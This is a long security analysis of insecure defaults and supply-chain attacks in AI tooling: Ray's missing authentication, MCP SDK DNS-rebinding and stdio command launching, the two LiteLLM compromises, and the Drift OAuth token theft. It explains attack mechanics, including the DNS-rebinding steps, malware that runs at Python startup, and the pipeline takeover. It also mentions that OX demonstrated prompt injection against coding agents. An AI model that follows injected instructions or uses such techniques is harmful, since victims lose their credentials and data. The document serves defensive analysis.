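Anyone who can reach an unprotected Ray cluster can run any program on it, because Ray is designed to run the code that people submit. TechTarget reports that Anyscale has listed Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that use Ray.

In August 2023, researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found that Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could connect to it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, the flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and attackers have exploited it since September 2023. It was one of five flaws researchers had reported in Ray. Anyscale fixed the other four but declined to treat this one as "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

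Anyscale argued that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. Ray trusts any machine that can connect, so the operator has to keep untrusted machines out. As an example, Anyscale cited one of the flaws it did fix, which let people run code by sending a malformed web address to Ray's control panel. Anyone able to send that address could already run the same code through the control panel's normal functions, so the flaw gave them no new power. On this view, adding a login would change nothing as long as only trusted people can connect. According to a summary on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, Anyscale still saw some value in authentication as an extra layer and planned to add it later.

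NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labelled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that Ray is not for use outside a strictly controlled network. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in another public database, still had the same label in October 2026. The dispute left Ray's users with no fix to install. Even a company that promptly applied every update had no authentication to switch on until the autumn of 2025.

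### The ShadowRay attacks

The security company Oligo reported the attacks in 2024 and named them ShadowRay. Clusters attract attackers because their powerful processors can mine cryptocurrency and their jobs often use credentials for other systems. TechTarget cites a warning that commands previously run on a cluster could expose such credentials.

Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that the attackers used the same disputed flaw to take over clusters and join them into a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that spread itself to other clusters. The attackers needed no flaw beyond the missing login, and according to Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back*, they used Ray's own tools for distributing work.

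Hive Pro also writes that the campaign exploited the flaw "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally". Hive Pro has most likely reported the number of reachable servers as the number compromised. An internet scan can count reachable servers, but showing that attackers had taken them over would require evidence from the machines themselves or from the attackers' systems.

### Ray turns authentication on by default

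Later that month, Anyscale offered authentication for the first time, in Ray 2.52. It requires users to send a token, a secret that all the machines in a cluster share, with each request. Operators had to turn it on themselves. A second CVE number, CVE-2025-34351, soon appeared for this default alone. The CVE programme rejected it partly because it overlapped with the first one and partly because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model", according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*. GCVE's *GHSA-GX77-XGC2-4888* (2025) notes that Anyscale already planned to change the default, but authentication was still off by default in May 2026, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*.

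| Ray version | Authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | None |
| 2.52 | Available, but off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 | On by default for clusters on one machine, with an exception |
| 2.61 | On by default for all clusters |

In version 2.59, Ray creates a token automatically if a script starts it on the script's own machine. But if an operator starts a cluster's main machine by hand with `ray start --head`, Ray uses a token only if one already exists. Otherwise it prints a warning and starts without authentication. In mid-November 2026, Ray's documentation for released versions still contained instructions for operators to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61. Until they upgrade, operators of multi-machine clusters have to turn on authentication themselves.

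These larger clusters probably come last because a strict default can break them. On a single machine, every program the user runs can read the same token file, but in a cluster, someone has to put the token on every machine, and any machine without it can't join. From version 2.61, Ray refuses to start a cluster's main machine without a token. Operators can still set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every machine, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

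A Ray cluster that uses tokens still needs a closed network. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so an eavesdropper could copy one and keep using it.

### Whether a documented default can be a vulnerability

The makers have a reasonable case. Most people who try Ollama run it on their own computer, where a password would be a nuisance and protect little. Ray's operators know their own networks and Anyscale doesn't, and Anyscale tells them plainly in the documentation to keep untrusted machines out. The CVE programme also needs to consider what a product is for when deciding what counts as a flaw. Otherwise it would have to list every tool that runs its users' code.

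However, that standard gives the maker a lot of say. Anyscale said that protection was the operator's job, and the CVE programme then rejected a report about the missing protection because it didn't fit Anyscale's security model. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of Orca Security objected that software without a login could at least block connections from outside the local network by default. He was also disappointed that Ray's makers disputed the CVE as a design choice instead of working to address it.

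A stronger objection is that only people who read the documentation see the warning. Suppose a company builds a document-search product on Ollama and sells it as a container. Its developer may have read the warning, or may have copied Ollama's Docker command from a tutorial. The customer who installs the product also gets Ollama's default setting, but may not know that Ollama is inside and has no reason to read its documentation.

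Companies in the middle of the supply chain can add the missing protection. In version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform, which includes Ray, Red Hat strengthened the default network restrictions around Ray clusters. Its customers benefit even if they don't know about the dispute. But this approach relies on every company that builds on Ray doing similar work.

The makers' response to the missing login matters more than whether it deserves a CVE number. Anyscale is changing Ray's default, although the official CVE record is still marked "Disputed". The new behaviour of `ray start --head` would suit Ollama as well. Ollama could keep working without a password at 127.0.0.1 and refuse to start on any other address until the owner sets one or explicitly declines. People who now reach their own server from a second computer would have to make that choice after updating. The Docker command would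 need separate treatment, because Docker opens the port outside the container, and Ollama can't detect from inside whether it is public.

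## Defaults in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Thousands of products follow it, so a weak default in MCP can spread much further than one in a single program such as Ollama or Ray. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware.

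Few developers write MCP's messages by hand, because they use official software kits (SDKs) for languages such as Python and TypeScript. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main kits in its July 2026 release announcement. That figure overstates the number of users, because automated build systems often download the same library again for every build, but a great many products do contain this code. Their developers are supposed to follow the specification, but the kits' defaults determine what happens if they do nothing.

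### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs a client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers data and tools, which are functions the model can call. In the retailer's case, the vendor's assistant would be the host, and an MCP server would look up orders. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model requests the order tool, the client passes the request to the server, and the result goes back to the model.

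Many MCP servers run on the user's laptop. With the local transport, stdio, the client starts the server on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. The server opens no network port, so other machines can't connect to it. With the web transport, Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently and accepts web requests from multiple clients. Developers sometimes use the web transport on a single machine too, for example so that several applications can share a server.

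### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that a developer may depart from with good reason. The rules below come from three of its documents as they stood after the July 2026 revision: *Streamable HTTP* (2026), *Authorization* (2026) and *Security Best Practices*.

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
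| Requests from websites | A web server checks which site each request comes from | MUST |
| Network binding | A web server on a user's machine listens only on 127.0.0.1 | SHOULD |
| Authentication | A web server checks who is connecting | SHOULD |
| Authorisation | Servers support MCP's scheme for granting limited access | Optional |
| One-click installation of a local server | The client shows the full command and asks for approval | MUST |
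| Sandboxing | The client runs local servers with restricted access to the machine | SHOULD |

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a developer can put a server on the internet with no login and break none of the MUST rules. It is optional partly because some servers, such as one that searches public documentation, have nothing to protect. A web server that supports authorisation should use MCP's version of OAuth, a common system that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. Local stdio servers should instead take their credentials from the environment they run in.

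The consent rule is newer than the protocol. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) pointed out that the specification had no explicit security requirements for clients that install servers with one click. An attacker could share an installation link containing a harmful command, and a client could run the command without showing it to the user. The coding programs Visual Studio Code and Cursor already asked for consent, and the proposal required all clients with one-click installation to do the same. Delimarsky acknowledged that some users will approve a malicious command anyway.

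### The missing protection against DNS rebinding

A web server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 appears to be out of reach of outsiders. But the user's browser is on the same machine, and it runs code from every website the user visits. Browsers normally stop code from one site from reading data from another, and they tell sites apart mainly by name. DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, gives attackers a way around this:

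1. The user opens a page on a site that the attacker controls, and the browser runs the page's code.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry for the site's name so that it points to 127.0.0.1.
3. The code sends another request to the same name. The browser believes it is still dealing with the attacker's site, but the request now goes to the MCP server on the user's machine, and the code can read the reply.

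To defend against DNS rebinding, a server only has to compare the request's Origin header with a list of sites it expects. The browser adds this header to name the site that the code making the request came from, and the code can't change it. The June 2025 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), already required servers to make this check.

The official Python and TypeScript SDKs included protection against DNS rebinding but disabled it by default. Developers had to configure `TransportSecuritySettings` in Python or turn on `enableDnsRebindingProtection` in TypeScript. A server that kept the default settings broke a mandatory rule of the standard.

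GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) explains that the flaw in the Python kit affected web servers running on the user's machine without authentication. A malicious website could use the server's tools or read its data as if it were the user. The damage could be serious if the server reads files or changes a database, though the flaw hardly matters for one that reports the weather. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes the same problem in the TypeScript kit. Servers that use stdio were safe because a browser can't send requests to them. The attack also needs the user to open the attacker's page while the server is running, so it is less convenient than attacking an open Ollama server.

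The maintainers published both flaws on 2 December 2025 and treated them as ordinary vulnerabilities, without the dispute that surrounded Ray's missing login. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), the official record, classes the Python flaw as "Insecure Default Initialization of Resource", a category for products that start in an unsafe state. The protection is on by default from version 1.23.0 of the Python kit, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) lists versions of the TypeScript kit before 1.24.0 as affected.

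To get the new default, each downstream project had to move to the new kit, test its server and publish a new version, which its users then had to install. The default covered only servers built in the kits' standard way, so developers who had assembled their own web server from the kits' parts had to add the check themselves. Companies further down the chain also had to track the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66416* lists it for the company's customers and offers no interim workaround that meets Red Hat's criteria.

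### OX Security's objection to how the kits start programs

In April 2026 the security company OX Security criticised another part of the kits, but this time the maintainers did not agree that anything was wrong. To start a local server, the kit passes the command in the client's configuration to the operating system without checking what it does. If the command does not start an MCP server, the client detects this only when it gets no proper reply, after the command has run. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any program with the host's privileges.

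On a laptop, this doesn't let the owner do anything new, since the owner could type the same command into a terminal. It becomes dangerous when a product lets other people fill in the configuration. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that lets users add a custom stdio server. If a company offers such a feature on its website, a customer can enter a command in place of a server, and the command runs on the company's machine.

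OX ran commands this way on six live services with paying customers. Its more than 30 private reports to developers led to 10 CVEs rated high or critical. Box, a cloud storage company, gives a later total of 14 CVEs and names LiteLLM, LangChain and LangFlow among the affected projects. Box adds that OX demonstrated attacks on coding programs such as Windsurf and Cursor through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), without the user having to click anything. OX also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. This suggests the marketplaces vet entries poorly, which would be a problem however the kits started programs.

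OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claims that the design exposes over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers "to complete takeover". These figures describe how widely people use MCP and are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over. The code in question is in the client half of the kits, so it doesn't expose a server that never starts another program. A client is at risk only if somebody untrusted can influence the command. Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* likewise concludes that the technical finding is narrower than a casual reader of the headline might assume. The six services and the CVEs are much better evidence of the risk than the download and server counts.

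Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told OX that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware. Zealynx's *Anthropic MCP SDK Vulnerability (April 2026)* quotes a fuller answer, in which Anthropic calls the way stdio starts programs "a secure default" and says that developers are responsible for checking the input. This left the makers of individual products to fix the problem themselves. OX says it helped patch numerous projects, and Box confirms that individual vendors issued patches. Each vendor had to find its own way to control the command, such as letting only administrators add servers or offering customers a fixed list. The kits did not change, so developers of new products can make the same mistake.

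### Whose account fits the specification

Anthropic is mostly right about the wording of the specification. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the transport as one in which the client launches the server, and it contains no rule about checking the command first. *Security Best Practices* states that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable" and recommends it to developers of local servers because it lets only the client reach the server. This makes stdio a secure default for protecting the server from other programs, but OX was concerned with protecting the host from a harmful command.

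The security company ARMO defended the design by comparing it with `npm install`, a command that developers use every day to download and run other people's code. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises ARMO's argument and rejects it as beside the point, because the same mistake kept appearing in products built on the kits. The comparison works for a developer who chooses a server for their own laptop, but not for a hosted service, where a stranger supplies the command that runs on the company's machine.

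For a related case, the specification's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker who gets into a client could take over the whole machine through a proxy, a separate service that starts stdio servers for the client. It recommends that such services sandbox the programs they start and ask for extra authorisation before dangerous commands. These are only recommendations, and the mandatory consent rule applies only to one-click installation. Consent wouldn't protect a hosted service anyway, because the attacker would be the one giving it. OX is therefore right that many developers get no firm warning where they need one, but this gap in the rules doesn't prove that every product built on the kits is vulnerable.

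This default would be harder for the kits' maintainers to fix than the one for DNS rebinding. A local server rarely needs to answer requests from unknown websites, so blocking them seldom causes problems. But a kit cannot reliably distinguish a legitimate command from a harmful one. It could permit only familiar launchers, such as `npx` for JavaScript or `python`, but those run whatever code they are given. A more realistic change would be to add a prominent warning to the kits and require hosted products to run commands from untrusted users only in a sandbox.

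### How many servers run without authentication

The specification recommends authentication but doesn't require it, and many operators don't use it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers reachable over the internet in May 2026. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

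Some of the open servers are probably meant to be public. The researchers checked a random sample of them and found one that exposed real sensitive information. That shows the danger is real, but one case is far too few to estimate how common it is. *Same Name, Different Server*, the census that traced most exposure to common templates and frameworks, suggests that many of the servers not meant to be public are open because nobody changed a default.

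*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Its researchers confirmed about 640 active servers in July 2026, tested 414 and found "authentication deficiencies" in 380, or 92%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks because the 92% covers a broad category of weaknesses, and the researchers count servers that need no credential at all separately. Their sample is also small next to the 21,000 MCP-related addresses that Censys estimated in May, and it changed quickly. Of 464 servers confirmed in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later. The 40.55% is the better estimate of the share of public servers that have no login.

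### The July 2026 revision

The specification's 28 July 2026 revision, still the latest in November, tightens the rules for servers that do use authorisation. When a client deals with many login services, an attacker who runs one of them could trick the client into sending the attacker a login code that an honest service had issued. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a rule against this attack. If the reply names the service that issued the code, the client MUST compare that name with the one it expected. For now, the specification only recommends (SHOULD) that login services include their name, though the maintainers expect to make this mandatory later. The revision also forbids clients to reuse one login service's credentials with another.

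None of this helps users of a server without a login, because authorisation is still optional. Upgrading a kit also does not automatically move a product to the new revision. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript kit's client still opens connections in the 2025 manner unless the developer chooses otherwise. This default keeps older servers working.

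## LiteLLM: one gateway library compromised twice

OX Security's findings about MCP also applied to LiteLLM, an AI gateway made by BerriAI. Its developers limited the risky feature to administrators, according to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"*. At the time, they were dealing with a bigger problem, as attackers had published two versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 that stole credentials from the machines of people who installed them. The developers rebuilt their release pipeline, but in October an attacker took control of the new pipeline and published a third malicious version through it.

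### Why the gateway holds so many keys

Every model provider has its own web address, request format and keys, so a program that uses three providers normally needs separate code for each. LiteLLM lets developers use one format for every provider it supports, about 140 according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. It comes as a Python library that a program can load and as a separate server, called the proxy, that a whole company can share.

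The company stores its provider keys on the proxy and gives each employee or program a key that works only there. When a request arrives, the proxy checks this key, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. It also tracks usage and costs, as ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes. This arrangement has security benefits because provider keys no longer sit in dozens of programs, and an administrator can cut off one user without affecting the others.

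But anyone who breaks into the proxy can take all the provider keys at once. The security company Check Point notes that these keys give direct access to services that charge for use, with no further login. It found a flaw that let anyone with an account on the proxy redirect a request to their own server with the provider's key still attached. LiteLLM has fixed this flaw. It also fixed a logging mistake in March that could write users' keys into the proxy's logs as plain text.

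ITPro reports that LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month. Many companies run it without having chosen it, because other AI platforms and tools include it.

### The malicious versions of March 2026

Attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to *LiteLLM Compromised* (2026), an article by Future AGI, which makes a rival gateway. They had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials, so they could upload directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's release pipeline. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so a developer who read it before installing would have found nothing wrong.

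In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy's main file and ran when a program loaded the proxy. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Each time Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in its installed libraries folder. These files mainly tell Python where to look for more libraries, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with `import`. As Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains, installing the package was therefore enough for the malicious code to run. It ran with every Python program on the machine, even those that didn't use LiteLLM.

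According to *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and its chief technology officer, Jaffer (2026), the code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and anything stored in environment variables, where many programs keep their provider keys. The code sent everything to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looks like the company's but isn't. It also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and installed a backdoor that could fetch more programs, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

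The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the attack came to light because the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor. At 11:48 somebody posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. By then the attackers controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, and they used it to close the warning an hour later. They also buried it under comments such as "Thanks, that helped!", apparently posted from other developers' stolen accounts. Boost Security counted 293 such comments out of 334. Around 13:00, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes, including some that held the settings of customers' live systems.

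Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image is built from a list of pinned versions and never picked up the malicious packages from PyPI. The people at risk had run `pip install litellm` without a version number and received the newest one, or had installed an agent framework or MCP server that fetched LiteLLM without a fixed version.

Pinning was probably not the only reason the image stayed clean. LiteLLM kept its credentials for publishing Docker images in the same place as those for PyPI. An attacker who had both could have published a malicious image despite the pinned list.

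### Doubts about the Trivy explanation

LiteLLM traces the theft of its credentials to Trivy, an Aqua Security program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline on the CircleCI service.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses that made the theft possible. All the pipeline's stages ran in one shared environment, so a program in the checking stage could read credentials that only the publishing stage needed. The credentials were static, so they worked until somebody changed them. And LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. The company believed at the time that a poisoned copy of Trivy ran during a security check, read the publishing credentials and passed them to the attackers.

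Boost Security looked for evidence of this and ruled out the most obvious route. The pipeline installed Trivy from Aqua's package store, and according to the build logs, every run that Boost sampled between 19 and 24 March used the clean version, 0.69.3. TeamPCP had also poisoned a Trivy component for GitHub's build service, but LiteLLM didn't use it. A build job or a developer could still have downloaded the poisoned program directly from GitHub or as a Docker image. Boost considers this the most likely path if Trivy was involved, but has no direct proof. A LiteLLM maintainer also publicly blamed Trivy, but cited a web page that drew partly on Boost's research, so the statement is not independent confirmation.

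The evidence against TeamPCP is much stronger. The attackers left the same kind of taunt at LiteLLM as at Trivy and apparently used the same stolen accounts to post comments. Boost had identified 95 accounts in the flood of comments about Trivy, and 89 of them also posted on the LiteLLM warning.

If the poisoned program ran on a developer's laptop, pinning Trivy in the pipeline would not have stopped the theft. LiteLLM still had good reason to fix all three weaknesses. The security job on CircleCI had access to over 230 stored values, most of them passwords and keys, and any other compromised tool in that job could have read them.

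### How long the March versions were available, and who was affected

LiteLLM states that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, but it tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. PyPI quarantined the packages at about 11:25, which stopped new downloads, and had deleted them by 16:00. The longer period is a sensible precaution because many companies keep their own copies of packages, and their machines could have installed LiteLLM from those copies after PyPI blocked it.

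LiteLLM also published user-contributed scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions. By default, the scripts covered 08:00 to 12:44, so a company that didn't change the times could have missed an installation in the afternoon.

The best evidence of the damage came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports this figure and a similar estimate from another company, CloudSEK, of close to 2,500 exposed organisations.

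A company's domain might appear in the data because one of its machines ran the malicious package, or because a supplier's machine held a password for one of its systems, so a listed domain doesn't mean that the attackers entered that company's network. One company can also own several domains. If CloudSEK worked from the same archive, its estimate doesn't independently confirm Hudson Rock's. But unlike download counts, these figures come from data that the attackers took, and they suggest that 40 minutes was long enough to affect a great many organisations.

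### How LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it used a new pipeline to publish a clean version, 1.83.0. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the main changes. LiteLLM ran security checks in isolated environments and moved the publishing stage to a separate repository. It replaced its stored PyPI password with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI issues a named pipeline a short-lived credential for uploading. It also signed its Docker images and prevented version tags from being moved to a different image. LiteLLM hoped these changes would give users confidence that its releases were safe and came from the company.

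LiteLLM also began paying outsiders to report security flaws and added an automatic security review of every code change. It patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks, according to its *May Townhall Updates*. By August it had hired a director of security, Oliver Jensen.

### From a published key to a malicious release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May. On 27 May, the company accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to its LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents write code changes and submit them to GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and drew up a list of keys to revoke. But nobody revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had a copy.

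The agent platform submitted code with a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the platform with access to only a few repositories. On 10 October, the attacker entered the platform with the master key, which the company had published 136 days earlier, and took the owner's token. The token gave the attacker full control of every LiteLLM repository and bypassed the second identity check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

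The attacker then planted code in internal repositories and used it to extract secrets from the company's automated jobs. This gave the attacker tokens belonging to two engineers and access to several internal systems, which the attacker searched mainly for keys to model providers.

To publish a malicious version, the attacker had to change where the release pipeline got its code. They tried to point it at a repository named `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real one, `BerriAI/litellm`, by a hyphen. The release repository required approval for such a change, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction and then made the change.

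The release also needed approval. Normally an engineer starts a release, and an account that works only on one device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any engineer approve a release that another had started, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. On 21 October, LiteLLM's official pipeline built version 1.107.0, signed it and published it.

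The malicious package reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the Docker registries at 11:46. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, but the Docker Hub images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the employees who could remove them. The images on GitHub's container registry were unavailable from 13:51, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026).

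Like version 1.82.8 in March, the October version ran whenever Python started. It also looked for the provider keys in the proxy's database and checked every hour for new code to run. Pip, the tool for installing and removing Python packages, starts Python, so trying to remove LiteLLM with pip would have run the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files directly before doing anything else, and preferably to rebuild the whole environment.

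### What the first reports got wrong

Early reports gave a different account of how the attacker got in. Help Net Security reported on 22 October that the attacker had apparently found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM proxy. LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. It had also noticed that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in its responses, which the proxy could then log. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* gave the same explanation.

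Both outlets were repeating what LiteLLM believed at the time. On 23 October the company published its final account, which it called authoritative, and acknowledged that some of its earlier updates were wrong or incomplete. According to this account, the attacker entered with the master key from May, took the owner's token from the agent platform and got the engineers' tokens through the automated jobs. This suggests that it is more urgent for companies to look for exposed keys that were never revoked than to patch their proxy and clean its logs. Patching and cleaning are reasonable precautions, but companies that know only the early version might not think to look for the keys.

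### Why the new controls did not stop the release

Most of the controls LiteLLM added after March protected against the use of a stolen publishing password. The attacker in October didn't need one because they could send commands to the pipeline.

| Control added after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| No stored PyPI password | The official pipeline uploaded the package with its own temporary credential |
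| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Restricted release repository | The attacker turned off the restrictions with the owner's token |
| Approval from a device in the office | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule, so two stolen tokens were enough |
| Version tags that can't be moved | The attacker published a new version, and general tags such as `latest` pointed to it |

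The relaxed approval rule probably made little difference. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token, and think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention. The decisive mistakes were leaving the master key active and giving an experimental tool the owner's token. Either revoking the key promptly or giving the tool a token with narrow permissions would have blocked this route.

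The restrictions on the release repository forced the attacker to make a more conspicuous change. But the owner's account could switch off the controls, so they offered little protection once someone had stolen the account's token. A stronger design would require a second person, using a separate device, to approve any change to the controls.

After the attack, LiteLLM temporarily removed everyone except one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token it had. It also replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. According to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*, it has signed releases without a stored key since 15 November. This prevents anyone from stealing the key and signing images elsewhere, but it would not have stopped the October release, because the official pipeline signed it.

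### What would have protected users

LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to figures from the security company Socket reported by Help Net Security. At that rate, it would have been downloaded roughly 240,000 times while version 1.107.0 was on PyPI. That isn't the number of victims, because automated builds inflate the count, as they do for MCP's kits, and some of the downloads were probably of older versions. But a company can also download a package once, build it into an image and run it on hundreds of machines.

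Pinning protected anyone who stayed on an earlier version, since the attackers put their code only in new releases. Docker users should pin to an image's hash, because a general tag such as `latest` can point to a different image an hour later. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* adds that finding `latest` in a configuration file after an attack doesn't show which image ran. But pinning doesn't help someone who chooses a malicious version, such as a developer who upgraded to 1.107.0 that afternoon and recorded its hash.

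Waiting before upgrading would have protected against that. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies spotted the October attack within six minutes of publication, and PyPI blocked the March versions in less than an hour. A company that installed only versions at least a day old would have avoided all three compromised versions. But if everyone had waited in March, the attack might have taken longer to discover, because it came to light through a crash on a user's machine. The six-minute detection in October suggests that security companies can now often find malicious versions before ordinary users install them.

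A more serious objection is that waiting, like pinning, delays security fixes. *August Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, reports that LiteLLM released 79 of them in one month. A company could wait a few days before routine upgrades but install an urgent fix once it has checked the package. In response to the March attack, LiteLLM itself planned to wait before upgrading the packages it depends on.

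Narrow credentials limit what malware can steal once it gets in. A company can give each application its own provider key with a spending limit, and run the gateway on a machine that holds no credentials for unrelated systems. The gateway still needs working provider keys, so malware inside it can probably reach them. A gateway normally contacts a short list of providers, and restricting outgoing connections to that list would help, because the malware in both attacks sent its data to lookalike LiteLLM addresses that would not have been on it. Anyone who ran a malicious version has to revoke the credentials on that machine, because the attacker's copies still work after LiteLLM is removed.

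These precautions apply to other AI packages too. On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of the library that the French AI company Mistral provides for its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service rather than through the library. Developers can reduce this risk by using fewer packages, but they then have to write and maintain more code themselves.

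### Early fixes for paying customers

Since the October attack, LiteLLM has also announced that it will now release fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry first, and publish them with a security notice only after organisations have had time to upgrade. The company argues that attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and quickly work out how to exploit the flaw in systems that haven't been upgraded.

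The concern is reasonable because LiteLLM's code is public. In spring 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw in how its proxy checks keys and released the corrected version before publishing the notice, Dholakia and Jaffer write in another *Security Update*. Anyone could have compared the old code with the new and found the flaw before the notice appeared. A private release would make that harder.

It would also give paying customers protection that other users don't have. LiteLLM already had a private distribution channel for its enterprise customers, and those who used it escaped the October attack. Under the new plan, paying customers will also receive the most important fixes first. Everyone else will keep running a version LiteLLM knows is dangerous, without a warning that might lead them to disable a feature or take the proxy off the internet. This conflicts with the secure-by-default principle,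 which calls for protection at no extra charge.

The secrecy may not last long either. Any customer who receives the private fix could find the flaw by comparing it with the public version, and an attacker could become a customer or steal a copy from one. The attacker would then know about the flaw before most users do. LiteLLM promises to release all security fixes publicly eventually. A delay of a day or two might protect more people than it harms, especially if LiteLLM publishes the fix immediately when it sees signs of an attack, but a delay of several weeks would be much harder to justify.

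## AI services connected to customers' data: Drift and Copilot

Customers of a hosted AI service can't pin it to one version or take it offline, as LiteLLM's users can, because the vendor runs the software. The main decision left to them is how much data to connect. Two cases from 2025 had very different outcomes for customers. Attackers broke into Salesloft, a sales-software company, and used the access that customers had given its Drift chat agent to copy those customers' data. Microsoft repaired a serious flaw in its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, before most customers knew about it.

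### How Drift gets into a customer's records

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors. Many also connect it to Salesforce, a hosted service where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests. They connect the two with OAuth, which MCP also uses to grant limited access. An administrator logs in to Salesforce with a password and a second proof of identity, sees a page listing the access Drift requests, and approves it. Salesforce then issues Drift a token, a long string of characters that Drift attaches to every later request in place of a login.

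OAuth normally uses two kinds of token. An access token gives an application access to the data but typically expires fairly soon. A refresh token lets the application obtain new access tokens without anyone logging in again, sometimes for months. A chat agent needs something like a refresh token because it has to work when no administrator is there to log in.

This is safer than giving Drift a password, because the permission can be limited to part of the data and the company can cancel it without locking out its staff. But an ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. Multi-factor login doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the login, which the administrator completed when setting up the connection.

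### The theft of August 2025

Salesloft hired Google's Mandiant to investigate, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* summarises the findings. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens Drift held for its customers.

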